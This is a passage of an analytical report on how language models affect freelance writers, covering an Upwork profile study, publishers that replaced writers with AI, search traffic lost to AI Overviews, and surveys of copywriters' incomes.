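Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for this effect on Upwork in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They collected the profiles of 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and counted the contracts each person had each quarter from January 2021 to March 2026, about 2.26 million in all. They examined which parts of a profile predict how much work a freelancer gets, and whether this changed more in the kinds of work that language models can do.

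Siddiq and Zhang divided each profile into four parts: how freelancers describe themselves, their credentials, their reputation on the platform, and their hourly rate. A small language model converted the text into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. For each quarter, they fitted a regression that used all four parts to predict a freelancer's contracts. They tested every prediction on freelancers left out of the fitting, so that memorizing who was busy wouldn't improve the results.

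Siddiq and Zhang then used Shapley values to divide the credit for a prediction among the four parts. This is hard because the parts overlap, as when a freelancer with a good degree also has good reviews. Shapley values give each part its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added to the model.

In an invented example with only two parts, the average freelancer gets 2 contracts a quarter. For one writer, the model predicts 3 contracts from reputation alone, 2.4 from price alone and 3.2 from both. Reputation adds 1.0 if it enters first and 0.8 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 if it enters first and 0.2 if it enters second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 1.2, the difference between this writer's prediction and the average. With four parts, the calculation requires 16 versions of the model.

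Finally, Siddiq and Zhang compared how these values changed in more and less exposed categories, using the task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The table gives the estimated change for the most exposed work, translation, relative to work with no exposure, such as audio production.

| Part of the profile | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description (title, text, skill tags) | −2.8% | −3.9% |
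| Credentials (education, past jobs, portfolio) | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation (past contracts, reviews, badges) | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| **These three together** | **−7.8%** | **−10.1%** |
| Hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients in exposed categories now care less about experience and more about price, and that this shift was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

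### Fewer jobs, or less regard for experience?

The 7.8% figure means that the three parts of the profile now add about 7.8% less to the predicted demand for an average translator, relative to someone in an unexposed trade. It doesn't mean that clients give experience 7.8% less weight when they compare two translators. The four Shapley values have to add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed workers fell by about 7.0% on the study's measure. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total decline follows mechanically from this. They find it informative that all three measures of experience fell while price rose.

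But that split could arise even if clients judge translators as they did before. Self-descriptions, past jobs and earlier contract titles reveal that someone is a translator, but an hourly rate mostly doesn't. The regression covers all trades together, so when clients hire fewer translators, it will tend to attribute the loss to the parts of the profile that identify them. The rise in the value of price is harder to explain this way, although it could come from a platform-wide shift towards cheaper freelancers if exposed trades charge less than average.

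In a second and more direct pair of tests, Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into halves, first by the strength of their profiles before ChatGPT and then by their hourly rates, and checked whether the gap in demand between the halves narrowed more in exposed work. The gap between stronger and weaker profiles narrowed by an additional 6.2% over the whole period and 10.3% in the last four quarters. Demand moved towards the cheaper half by 3.2% over the whole period, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 7.9% in the last four quarters.

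The profile result has a weakness that also affected Hui and colleagues' results for high earners. Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as the logarithm of contracts plus one, which understates losses among people with little work. If every writer lost a fifth of their contracts, this measure would fall by about 0.20 for someone who had nine a quarter but only 0.03 for someone who had one every five quarters, and the gap between them would narrow. Freelancers with strong profiles were already much busier, so some or all of the 6.2% could come from how demand was measured.

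The measurement problem affects the price comparison less, because the cheaper and more expensive halves started with more similar amounts of work. The 7.9% shift in the last year is therefore probably the study's best evidence for commoditization, but it isn't very strong. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly reassigned the exposure scores among job types 2,000 times, 12% of the reassignments produced a price effect at least as large as the observed one, and 17% did so for profiles in the last year. Only 0.5% produced both effects in the expected direction, which is more persuasive, although the measurement problem with profiles remains.

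Another limitation is that all the profile data except reputation, which Siddiq and Zhang reconstructed for each quarter, come from a single snapshot in March 2026. They therefore used 2026 descriptions and rates to predict hiring in 2021. This seems acceptable for rates, since the standard deviation is about $8 for one freelancer's rate over time and about $46 between freelancers. The snapshot also leaves out everyone who had closed their account. If experienced writers were more likely than beginners to find other work and leave, the data would miss some of the people most relevant to the study.

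### What the study can say about writers

Siddiq and Zhang don't report a separate estimate for writing, but they give content writing, copywriting and most other writing categories an exposure score of 0.615, compared with 0.8 for translation. They assume that effects rise linearly with exposure, so their results can be scaled down for writing. For a copywriter, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation would have fallen by about 6.1%, and the contribution of price would have risen by about 0.9%.

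These are interpolations, and the creative writing score is a good reason to distrust them. That score is 0.667, so the same calculation implies that commissioned fiction lost more than copywriting, but Teutloff and colleagues measured fiction posts directly and found no significant fall. Blog posts, grant proposals and résumés also get the same exposure score. Search engine optimization scores nearly zero even though many freelancers in that field also write articles, so the comparison group probably includes some writers.

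An older study by Hui and colleagues, which looked at writers directly, found no sign that highly rated or high-earning writers lost less than others. Siddiq and Zhang's results, which run to 2026 but mix writing with other trades, suggest the same. Even on the mildest reading, everyone loses the same share of their work, and experience offers no protection against that loss. Experienced writers would still get more work than beginners, but from a smaller market.

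### The case for a surviving high-value tier

People who tell writers to move upmarket could reply that these studies measure the wrong kind of skill. A profile with ten years of experience and perfect reviews shows that someone writes good articles, but it may be weak evidence that they can interview a client's engineers or take responsibility for a document that could get the company sued. Jobs that require those abilities have a low *s* in the model of Fukui and colleagues, which means the result still depends heavily on the person. If one worker is twice as good as another and only a tenth of the tasks are standardized, the better worker still produces 87% more value.

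Freelance companies are counting on more complex work. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that Fiverr is responding to AI by concentrating on more complex projects. In Upwork's (2026) second-quarter results, its chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation" while demand for complex projects was growing. Upwork's active clients fell by 4% over the year, but spending per client rose by 5%. In the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported that spending per client rose again to a record $5,418, and that value per contract was 9% higher than a year earlier.

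Averages like these rise when small jobs disappear, even if large jobs aren't growing. Upwork also says that AI assistants are disrupting the search traffic that used to bring clients to the platform, which may have reduced the number of small clients. Contracts worth $100,000 or more increased by 7%, which is better evidence that large jobs are growing, because losing small contracts can't cause that increase.

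Whether writers share in this growth is much less clear. The studies of job posts offer some support. Teutloff and colleagues found no statistically clear fall in substitutable work lasting more than three weeks, and Upwork saw demand for high-value content writing rise in August 2025. But few articles or even books cost $100,000, and Upwork doesn't say how many of those large contracts involve writing. Work by freelancers with AI skills grew by 55% to $112 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 12% of the platform's total, so much of the growth in large contracts may be going to people who set up AI systems for clients.

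## Websites and content companies that replaced writers with language models

Ramp's records show when a company stopped paying freelancers, but not how it got its text written afterwards. Publishers and website owners are easier to follow because their articles are public and other journalists examine them. Several have used language models for explainers, product reviews and short news items, which contract writers also sell. The known cases are a poor guide to how common this is, since a company usually makes the news only when something has gone wrong. They are more useful for learning which part of the work a model took over and what happened to the people who used to do it.

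### CNET's finance explainers

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance articles that its own AI system had drafted. The articles carried the byline "CNET Money Staff", and PBS reports that readers had to click on it to learn that software was involved. According to Gizmodo, the news site Futurism exposed the practice about two months later.

CNET then audited the articles and corrected 41 of the 77, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said a small number needed substantial correction and others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names and vague wording. CNET also edited some for plagiarism.

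Human editors had already missed these errors. According to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023), editors generated each draft with the system, then edited and expanded it before publication. Fluent text is hard to check because a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one. The audit covered only the AI articles, so there is no comparable error rate for CNET's human writers.

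CNET's AI trial was too small to replace many people. Its 77 articles were about 1% of what the site published during the trial. CNET's owner, Red Ventures, also used AI at other sites, including Bankrate and CreditCards.com, so the group may have automated more.

### Product reviews at Sports Illustrated

In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of invented authors. WKBW reported that Futurism relied on an anonymous person involved in creating the content, and that the magazine's union was "horrified" and demanded an explanation.

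The magazine's publisher, The Arena Group, denied that the articles were AI-generated. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *'Sports Illustrated' Parent Rebuts 'Futurism' Expose*, it said it had licensed the reviews from an outside company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people wrote and edited all of them, some under pen names. The Arena Group removed the reviews while it investigated and, according to The Daily Wire, ended the partnership.

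The accounts of the Sports Illustrated case conflict, so it is weak evidence that a model replaced anyone. If one did, it probably replaced AdVon's writers and not the magazine's, because Sports Illustrated had already outsourced its product reviews. Such outsourcing is typical of contract writing, where several companies can stand between the writer and the name at the top of the page. The public learned that bylines were invented, but still doesn't know how many paid writers wrote under them or whether AdVon later needed fewer.

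### Writers replaced at Clickout Media

Clickout Media is a much clearer case of software taking over people's work. The company buys established websites, replaces their journalists with AI and earns money from links to online casinos. People in the trade call this "parasite SEO" because it uses a respected site's search ranking to bring readers to pages that would not rank well on their own.

Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, interviewed Ben Touati, a former language teacher who signed a contract with Clickout Media in January 2024 and described the job as a lifelong dream. After Clickout made him redundant, AI-written articles kept appearing under his name for several days. They are still online, now under someone else's byline.

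The quality was often poor. Clickout's AI reporters filled three sports sites with mistakes, and the review aggregator Metacritic removed Videogamer, another Clickout site, over a fraudulent AI-written review. Clickout told Waugh in 2026 that it still uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits". Its revenue in 2024 was £40 million, but its accounts don't show how much of that came from AI-written pages.

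### McClatchy and Quartz in 2026

McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers in the United States, introduced what it calls a content scaling agent in spring 2026. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* describes it as a summarization tool that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. It mostly produces shorter versions of articles that McClatchy's reporters have already written. Reporters in unionized newsrooms refused to have their names on these versions, and many papers used editors' names instead. Union members at the Tri-City Herald reviewed dozens of the pieces and told The Stranger they had found errors in many. One piece confused a waterfront development with the city it is named after.

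In September McClatchy laid off at least 90 unionized journalists and media workers. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. The Miami Herald and the Tacoma News Tribune each lost the reporter who covered city hall.

These 90 jobs don't count as work that a model now does. A tool that shortens articles can't attend a council meeting, and it needs reporters to write the originals. McClatchy seems to have decided to pay for less reporting and more cheap content. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that executives told staff in November that local journalism was no longer a viable business. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel,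 2026) describes a plan that includes four new AI-driven websites with names like Crime Hunter and Camp & Country.

McClatchy's layoffs also appear to have a financial cause. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* mentions a $34 million drop in revenue, and Abu-Fadel reports that in a year the company lost 17% of its paying digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors. McClatchy told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs, but it had an incentive to say so, because under US labour law an employer that claims it cannot pay may have to open its books to the union.

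The business site Quartz is a purer example of a model doing the writing. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one writer, Cris Tolomia, published at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. That would be one article about every nine minutes in an eight-hour day. Most were rewrites of other outlets' stories, and an AI detector rated one Quartz feature entirely machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the pace alone makes heavy use of a model very likely. If a person can rewrite five such stories a day, Quartz would need about ten people to match that output.

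Quartz still appears to offer original journalism in its newsletters, and other publishers divide the work similarly. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Cleveland's Plain Dealer has "AI rewrite specialists" do nearly all the writing for some of its reporters, so the reporters can spend their time gathering information. This fits Imas's argument about jobs with several tasks, because a reporter who no longer writes still has a job, while a freelancer who only rewrites has no other service to sell.

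### What the errors stopped

Few of the companies that replaced writers with language models went back to paying writers. This suggests that the models could do the work, although the mistakes at CNET in 2023 gave people a reasonable basis for thinking they couldn't.

Public criticism led companies to change labels, suppliers and subjects more often than it led them to stop using models. CNET paused its AI articles, but Guglielmo soon made clear that the pause was temporary, and the site began to label AI content more openly. The Arena Group dropped a supplier. Gannett, the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, stopped publishing AI-generated recaps of high school sports after they turned out badly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Gannett began using AI for several local sites near Boston two years later. Clickout and McClatchy continued using AI despite the errors.

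At least one newspaper has retreated from machine writing. The Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee machine-written material, but an employee told Mills Rodrigo that this person now simply reports on real estate. There may be many more such cases, because journalists have nothing to expose when a website tries a model and quietly returns to freelancers.

Whether errors make automation a bad deal depends on what they cost the publisher. Suppose a writer charges $200 for an article, and a machine draft costs $80 including a person's corrections. Suppose also that the machine version adds an error in 53 of every 100 articles, as if CNET's human writers had made none. The publisher saves $120 per article, so it comes out ahead as long as the average error costs it less than about $226:

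$$\frac{200-80}{0.53}\approx 226$$

A site that gives financial advice under a trusted name could easily lose more than that from a bad mistake, while a page that exists to carry casino links probably loses much less. The early failures are therefore better evidence about which publishers can tolerate errors than about whether models can write web articles. CNET's error rate comes from a system built in 2022, so it is a poor guide to current models' errors.

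### The pay for correcting machine text

Most of these companies still need people to check the model's output, and some copywriters now earn part of their income this way. The BBC's *'I'm being paid to fix issues caused by AI'* describes one of them, Kashish Barot in Gujarat, India, who edits AI content to make it seem more human. ProCopywriters' *How to make ChatGPT sound like a human* (2025) reports that more clients are hiring copywriters to repair AI text that failed to connect with readers. ProCopywriters is a trade body for copywriters, so it has an interest in reporting demand for their work.

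Some clients hire a copywriter after trying a model and being disappointed. They may well pay the usual rate, since the copywriter often has to start again. Other clients send a machine draft every time for routine correction and expect a discount because "the writing is already done".

For routine correction, hourly pay falls if the fee drops by a larger percentage than the time. If the $200 article used to take five hours, the writer earned $40 an hour. A client who pays $80 to have a machine draft corrected is still paying $40 an hour if the job takes two hours. The rate doubles if the job takes one hour and halves if it takes four. Even at the same hourly rate, the writer needs two and a half times as many assignments to earn the same income, and clients may not have that many.

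The CNET episode suggests that careful correction will often take longer than clients expect. An editor correcting a machine draft has to trace every fact to a source, which a writer who researched the article would already know. If a client pays for two hours, the editor may fix the style and leave the errors in. Salaried staff can be given this work on top of their usual jobs. The Sacramento Bee's newsroom learned of McClatchy's tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review a machine summary of the reporter's own story.

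### How many visits AI answers take

Even if no publisher uses a model, writers can also lose web work when search engines answer readers' questions themselves. Google has done this since May 2024 with summaries called AI Overviews. It argues that these help publishers by sending users to the sources. Services that summarize the news have helped publishers before, which gives the argument some support. According to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News became unavailable in Spain.

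The best test so far is a randomized experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States who agreed to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks. For one group, Google worked as usual. For a second, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap so that users wouldn't notice. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of its members dropped out or got around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

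When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links, compared with 0.61 for people who had it removed by the extension. The Overviews cut clicks by 38% (a later summary from the Indian School of Business gives 39.8%). Both groups searched equally often, so extra searches didn't make up the loss. Users were as satisfied without the Overviews as with them.

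The 38% applies only to searches with an Overview, which made up about 42% of the total. If the other searches produce as many clicks as these would have without a summary, the loss across all searches is

$$0.42\times0.38\approx0.16$$

or 16%. If the other searches produce twice as many clicks, the loss is about 10%, and if they produce half as many, it is about 22%. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so the figure for phones could be different.

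Several records of actual traffic show larger losses, and one shows a much smaller one:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Google searches that lead to a click | 2024 to early 2026 | −19% |
| Publishers' page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Visits that Google Search sends to publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Publishers' page views from all sources | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |

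The first row comes from The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), which gives the share of searches that end without a click as 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026. That share had already risen from 49% in 2019, while Google was adding other kinds of direct answer, so the share of searches with a click fell by about 5% a year before 2024. Two more years of that trend would account for a 10% fall, which leaves about 10% for AI Overviews and anything else new.

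The second and third rows use data from Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers. The 34% comes from Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The 40% comes from Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026), which also reported that this fall was twice as steep as the one a year earlier. With a 20% fall followed by a 40% fall, publishers lost about 52% of their Google Search visits in two years.

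On these figures, the AI Overviews that Agarwal and Sen tested explain less than half of the publishers' loss. Some of the rest could be due to AI, because the experiment's comparison leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching, and publishers may depend more than other sites on searches that Google now answers itself. But changes in Google's page rankings and in public interest in the news could also contribute. AI Overviews probably reduce clicks by about 40% where they appear, and reduce all clicks from Google to other websites by 10% to 20%.

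Publishers' total audience has held up better, as the last row shows. According to Search Engine Land, direct visits and visits from links in private messages have grown while search traffic has shrunk. Visitors from ChatGPT tripled in 2025 but made up less than 1% of the total. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows a steeper decline, with visits to top US news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. However, November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, so traffic in almost any later month would look low by comparison.

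### Jobs lost with the traffic

Business Insider is the closest example of a publisher cutting jobs because it lost readers. Its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and it cut 21% of its staff in May 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, reports a further cut of about a quarter in December 2026. If it hired no one in between, the two rounds would leave about 59% of the original staff (0.79 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59).

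Business Insider's chief executive, Christian Baesler, blamed less reliable traffic from search and social media and the growing number of questions that AI answers directly. AI can explain only part of the 55% fall in traffic, because the fall began before ChatGPT existed and two years before AI Overviews. Executives may also prefer to blame technology for problems with their own strategy. Business Insider is trying to make readers come for a particular writer, as readers of novels often do, by building newsletters and events around individual journalists. From 2027, it plans to give the leading ones a share of the value they create.

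Smaller sites often have fewer resources to absorb losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed Google's AI summaries for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Both cases are extreme, and the explanation for the first loss is Stereogum's own.

Newspapers didn't single out writers for cuts soon after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared job advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles at 30 large news sites with advertisements for all other roles at the same companies. Hiring shrank overall, but the share of editorial posts rose. That rising share is better evidence than their estimate of 7.6 extra editorial posts relative to other roles, because the estimate counts posts instead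 of percentages. If other roles are more numerous, an equal percentage fall in both groups would also produce a positive number.

Zhao and Berman's main analysis ends in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, and their sample consists of large newspapers and broadcasters such as The New York Times and CNN. The study has little bearing on blogs that buy articles to attract search traffic, where contract writers are more likely to find work.

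For that kind of client, lost traffic and cheap machine text reinforce each other. A site might pay $200 for an article and earn $250 from 10,000 visits at 2.5 cents each. If the article loses 16% of its visits, it earns $210 and is still just worth ordering. If it loses 40%, it earns $150, and the site will either stop ordering such articles or switch to corrected machine drafts at $80. If it switches, a model has replaced the writer, but the site might have kept the writer if traffic had not fallen. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall in writing posts on freelance platforms since 2024 comes from lost traffic and how much from machine text. The earlier fall of about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's release can't be due to AI Overviews, which didn't yet exist.

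The loss of search visits should reduce demand for advertising copy less than demand for articles. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews did not change how often people clicked on sponsored links, so companies that pay for their visitors still need advertisements, whether a person or a language model writes them.

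## Copywriters and ghostwriters: what hired writers report

Job posts and company accounts show what buyers of writing do, but much contract writing is arranged outside online platforms. A copywriter with a dozen regular clients can lose half of them without the loss appearing in Upwork's figures. Surveys can reach such writers, but the results depend on who responds and whether they can tell why they lost work.

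### Copywriters use AI more and like it less

The trade body ProCopywriters has run its anonymous survey of commercial writers ten times. The survey is open to anyone who writes commercially in the UK or for UK clients, including content designers and people who write the text in apps, and 573 people answered in early 2026. According to ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026), 74% of them use generative AI at work, up from 59% two years earlier. Yet 64% would press a button that erased the technology from the world.

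When ProCopywriters published these results in July, it mistakenly gave the share who would have pressed the button in 2025 as 45%, probably by swapping two digits, and remarked on the unusual 19-point swing. *Why are day rates rising in an age of AI?* (van der Luijt, 2025) had given the figure as 54% the summer before, and ProCopywriters now gives 54%. The share therefore rose by 10 points in a year, not 19.

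That is still more than chance would easily produce. The 2025 round, ProCopywriters' *What's it like to be a copywriter?*, had 474 respondents. If both rounds were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{474}+\frac{0.64\times0.36}{573}}\approx0.030$$

A 10-point rise is more than three times that. AI use rose only 5 points over the same year, from 69% to 74%, which could be chance. But neither round was a random sample, so a change in who chose to answer could explain part of either rise.

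The button question doesn't measure lost work. ProCopywriters doesn't know why respondents would press the button and suggests that their objections could be environmental, ethical or cultural. In ProCopywriters' *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026), 35% of respondents said that a client, employer or colleague obliged them to use AI, up from 19% a year earlier. Nearly three in ten pieces of finished copy contained AI-generated text when they reached the client. Many of these writers have kept the client but can no longer choose how to do the work, and some now correct machine drafts.

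### Rising day rates and modest incomes

The median freelance day rate in the 2026 survey was £440, up from £430 a year earlier and about 10% more than in 2024. The latest increase, 2.3%, is probably less than inflation. Even so, one would not expect rates to rise if copywriters were competing with software on price.

Van der Luijt, a copywriter, thinks that clients have tried AI, seen its limits and are now willing to pay for people who can interpret a brief and advise on strategy. That may be true of some clients. But the median can also rise when the cheapest copywriters leave, even if nobody raises their prices. Freelance platforms lost many of their small, simple jobs after ChatGPT's release, so this has probably happened to some extent.

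A freelancer's income also depends on how many days clients pay for. A copywriter who lost a fifth of their paid days and raised their rate by 10% would earn 12% less (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). The median freelancer in the survey earned £33,000, which is equivalent to 75 days at £440 a day. This comparison is rough because some freelancers work part-time, many charge by the project, and all of them spend unpaid time looking for work.

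Employed copywriters are better off, with a median income of £48,000. Only 5% of them were considering going freelance, which ProCopywriters calls a sharp drop from earlier surveys, in which freelancing was the natural next step for a dissatisfied employee. Copywriters now seem to regard freelancing as a worse option than before.

AI is only part of the reason for copywriters' difficulties. In the past year, 51% of freelancers had an invoice paid late and 70% had at least one client stop replying, but ProCopywriters says these problems are older than AI. People who run copywriting agencies named economic uncertainty (68%) and finding the right clients (65%) as major obstacles more often than AI-generated content (44%). The last two obstacles may overlap, because clients are harder to find when some write their own copy with a model.

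### Four in ten freelancers blame AI for lost income

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), a larger survey, asked directly about lost income. It collected answers from 1,190 writers and editors and 291 fiction authors in August and September 2025. The agency Gotham Ghostwriters paid for the study. Gotham, professional associations and newsletters for writers helped recruit respondents. Bernoff, a business author and ghostwriter, says that Gotham did not influence or review the findings.

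Among the 806 respondents who freelanced or worked in an agency of ten people or fewer, 40% said AI had reduced their income, 53% saw no change and 7% said it had raised their income. For demand, 45% reported a fall and 6% a rise. The results vary with how much the writers use AI themselves:

| Respondent's own use of AI | AI reduced income | AI raised income |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (daily, six or more kinds of task a week) | 31% | 25% |
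| Basic (three to five kinds of task a week) | 36% | 8% |
| Dabbler (occasional, or one or two kinds of task a week) | 42% | 6% |
| Nonuser | 44% | 1% |

Even among advanced users, more people lost income than gained it. If nonusers are right to blame AI for their lost income, the losses must come from clients or competitors who use it, since nonusers can't have used it to work faster and charge less.

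Bernoff advises writers to use AI more, partly because advanced users have a median income of $120,100, 64% more than nonusers. That gap alone doesn't show that using AI more raises income. Dabblers earn slightly more than basic users, even though they use AI less. The groups also do different jobs. Among content marketing writers, 26% are advanced users, compared with 6% of journalists and 2% of copy editors. Some of these jobs pay better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay in 2025 at $62,200 for journalists and $90,390 for technical writers, and Bernoff found three times as many advanced users among technical writers as among journalists. Writers with plenty of well-paid work also have more reason to try tools that save time.

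Writers who use AI estimated that it had made them 31% more productive on average, while fiction authors who use it estimated a 57% gain. If the first estimate is right, a freelancer finishes the same work in 24% less time (1/1.31 ≈ 0.76) and needs 31% more orders to fill the same hours, but only 6% of freelancers report increased demand. A writer who charges per article and gets the same number of orders has more free time but earns no more. Clients may eventually expect more work in that time. Among advanced users, 37% already say that managers or clients expect more from them in the same number of hours, compared with 16% of nonusers.

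Losses among salaried writers look smaller. Only 10% of those in companies and larger agencies said their employer had laid off writers in the expectation that AI would make the others more productive, though another 17% didn't know. Bernoff also found that 43% of writers personally knew someone who had lost a job to AI, which sounds much worse but needn't be. If a typical respondent knows 30 other writers, and AI has cost 2% of writers their jobs, about 45% of respondents would know at least one of them:

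$$1-0.98^{30}\approx0.45$$

These are the newest results available. In autumn 2026, Gotham and Bernoff were collecting responses to a second questionnaire, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026). They plan to publish the findings in early 2027.

### Pessimism is a poor guide to which jobs are going

Bernoff breaks the income results down by AI use and not by occupation, so we can't tell whether copywriters lost more than ghostwriters. The breakdown by occupation covers how many people use AI and what they expect:

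| Occupation | Use AI at least sometimes | Expect fewer opportunities for writers in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Speechwriters | 70% | 80% |
| Journalists | 44% | 77% |
| Book ghostwriters | 68% | 71% |
| Nonfiction authors | 58% | 70% |
| Content marketing writers | 73% | 68% |
| Technical writers | 52% | 59% |

Bernoff reports that 60% of copywriters and 42% of fiction authors use AI, but doesn't list copywriters' expectations separately. Some occupations have little more than 50 respondents, and even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so only the widest gaps in the table deserve much attention.

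Content marketing writers are less gloomy than speechwriters, even though the blog posts and web articles they write are among the jobs that have declined on freelance platforms. Perhaps this is because so many of them use AI, and writers who use it are generally more optimistic, or because the content writers who lost the most had already found other work by the time Bernoff asked. A quarter of hired writers and editors have considered giving up their career because of AI, compared with 19% of fiction authors. This fits the idea that contract writing is under more pressure, but the difference is small.

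Technical writers, the least pessimistic group in the table, are doing no better than other writers in the official statistics. The latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* lists 46,400 jobs in the United States in 2025, about 7% fewer than the 50,100 an earlier edition gave for 2023. Median pay fell from $91,670 in 2024 to $90,390 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Technical writers prepare manuals and instructions, and they spend much of their time finding out from engineers how a product works, which should make them harder to replace than someone who only drafts text. Many work for technology and consulting firms, which may have cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

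### How much the official figures can settle

The number of jobs for writers and authors, the official category that combines copywriters with novelists, also fell by about 7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Careers in Reading* lists 150,700 jobs in 2023, and by 2025 there were 140,300. Median pay rose 4.4% over those two years, from $73,690 to $76,910, which probably didn't quite keep up with prices.

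The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to expect 158,400 jobs for writers and authors by 2033 and now expects about 139,800 by 2035. More than half of the 18,600 difference comes from the lower number of jobs at the start of the newer forecast. The rest comes from the Bureau now expecting almost no change over the following decade, instead of 5% growth. For technical writers, the Bureau says that AI tools may slow job growth by making each person more productive, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

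A 7% fall is much smaller than the decline in writing posts on freelance platforms, and employment may not have fallen at all. In May 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated from its survey of employers that 49,450 people worked as salaried writers and authors, with a relative standard error of 8.2%. The true number could easily have been anywhere from 41,000 to 58,000, a much wider range than 7% either way.

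Those 49,450 employees held about a third of the 150,700 jobs. Self-employed people, whom the Bureau's pay figures leave out, held nearly all the rest. The earnings estimates that DCMS, the UK's culture department, publishes for its sectors also cover only employees. If AI halved the income of every freelance copywriter in both countries, median pay in these statistics wouldn't change.

The job count includes self-employed people, but it can miss lost work. A freelance writer whose work falls from five days a week to three still has a job. So in principle, a 7% fall in jobs and lost income for 40% of freelancers could both be right.

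### Who answers a survey about AI

The 40% could itself be well off the mark, in either direction. Writers who have lost work to AI have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire about it. If they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a true share of 25% would show up as 40%, because 25 writers in every 100 would count double:

$$\frac{2\times25}{2\times25+75}=0.40$$

Respondents must also judge for themselves why their income fell, because clients rarely explain why they have stopped ordering. They may find it easier to blame AI than a weak economy or their own work.

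This selection is much stronger in collections of personal stories. The journalist Brian Merchant published accounts by 12 copywriters in his series *AI Killed My Job*. Willison (2025) recommends them as a tough read in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*. One contributor had hoped to employ other people but ended up editing AI text. Such accounts are good evidence of how people lose work, but they can't establish how often it happens, because a series on that subject leaves out copywriters whose businesses are doing well.

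People who have left the trade cause the opposite error. A former copywriter who now teaches probably doesn't read newsletters for copywriters or fill in their surveys. Bernoff also excluded anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week, which keeps out hobbyists but also professionals who have lost nearly all their clients. Suppose AI had driven 150 out of 1,000 freelancers out of the trade or below ten hours a week. If 40% of the other 850 reported lower income, that would be 340 people, and AI would have hurt 490 of the original 1,000, or 49%.

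The respondents also come from the more secure end of the trade. Bernoff's writers and editors have an average age of 51 and a median income of $91,200, and many belong to professional networks. The survey is unlikely to include students who sell product descriptions for $20 each. If language models replace cheap and simple work first, a survey of established professionals will understate the harm to the whole trade. Still, many of these established writers say they have lost income, which adds to the evidence from Upwork that experience offers limited protection.

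Neither survey gives the size of the losses. A freelancer who lost 5% of their income and one who lost 80% both count once in the 40%. Collett's survey has the same limitation. The University of Cambridge reports a nearly identical share, 39%, of British novelists with income losses from AI, but this doesn't show that novelists are hit as hard as copywriters.

### Ghostwriters who work from interviews

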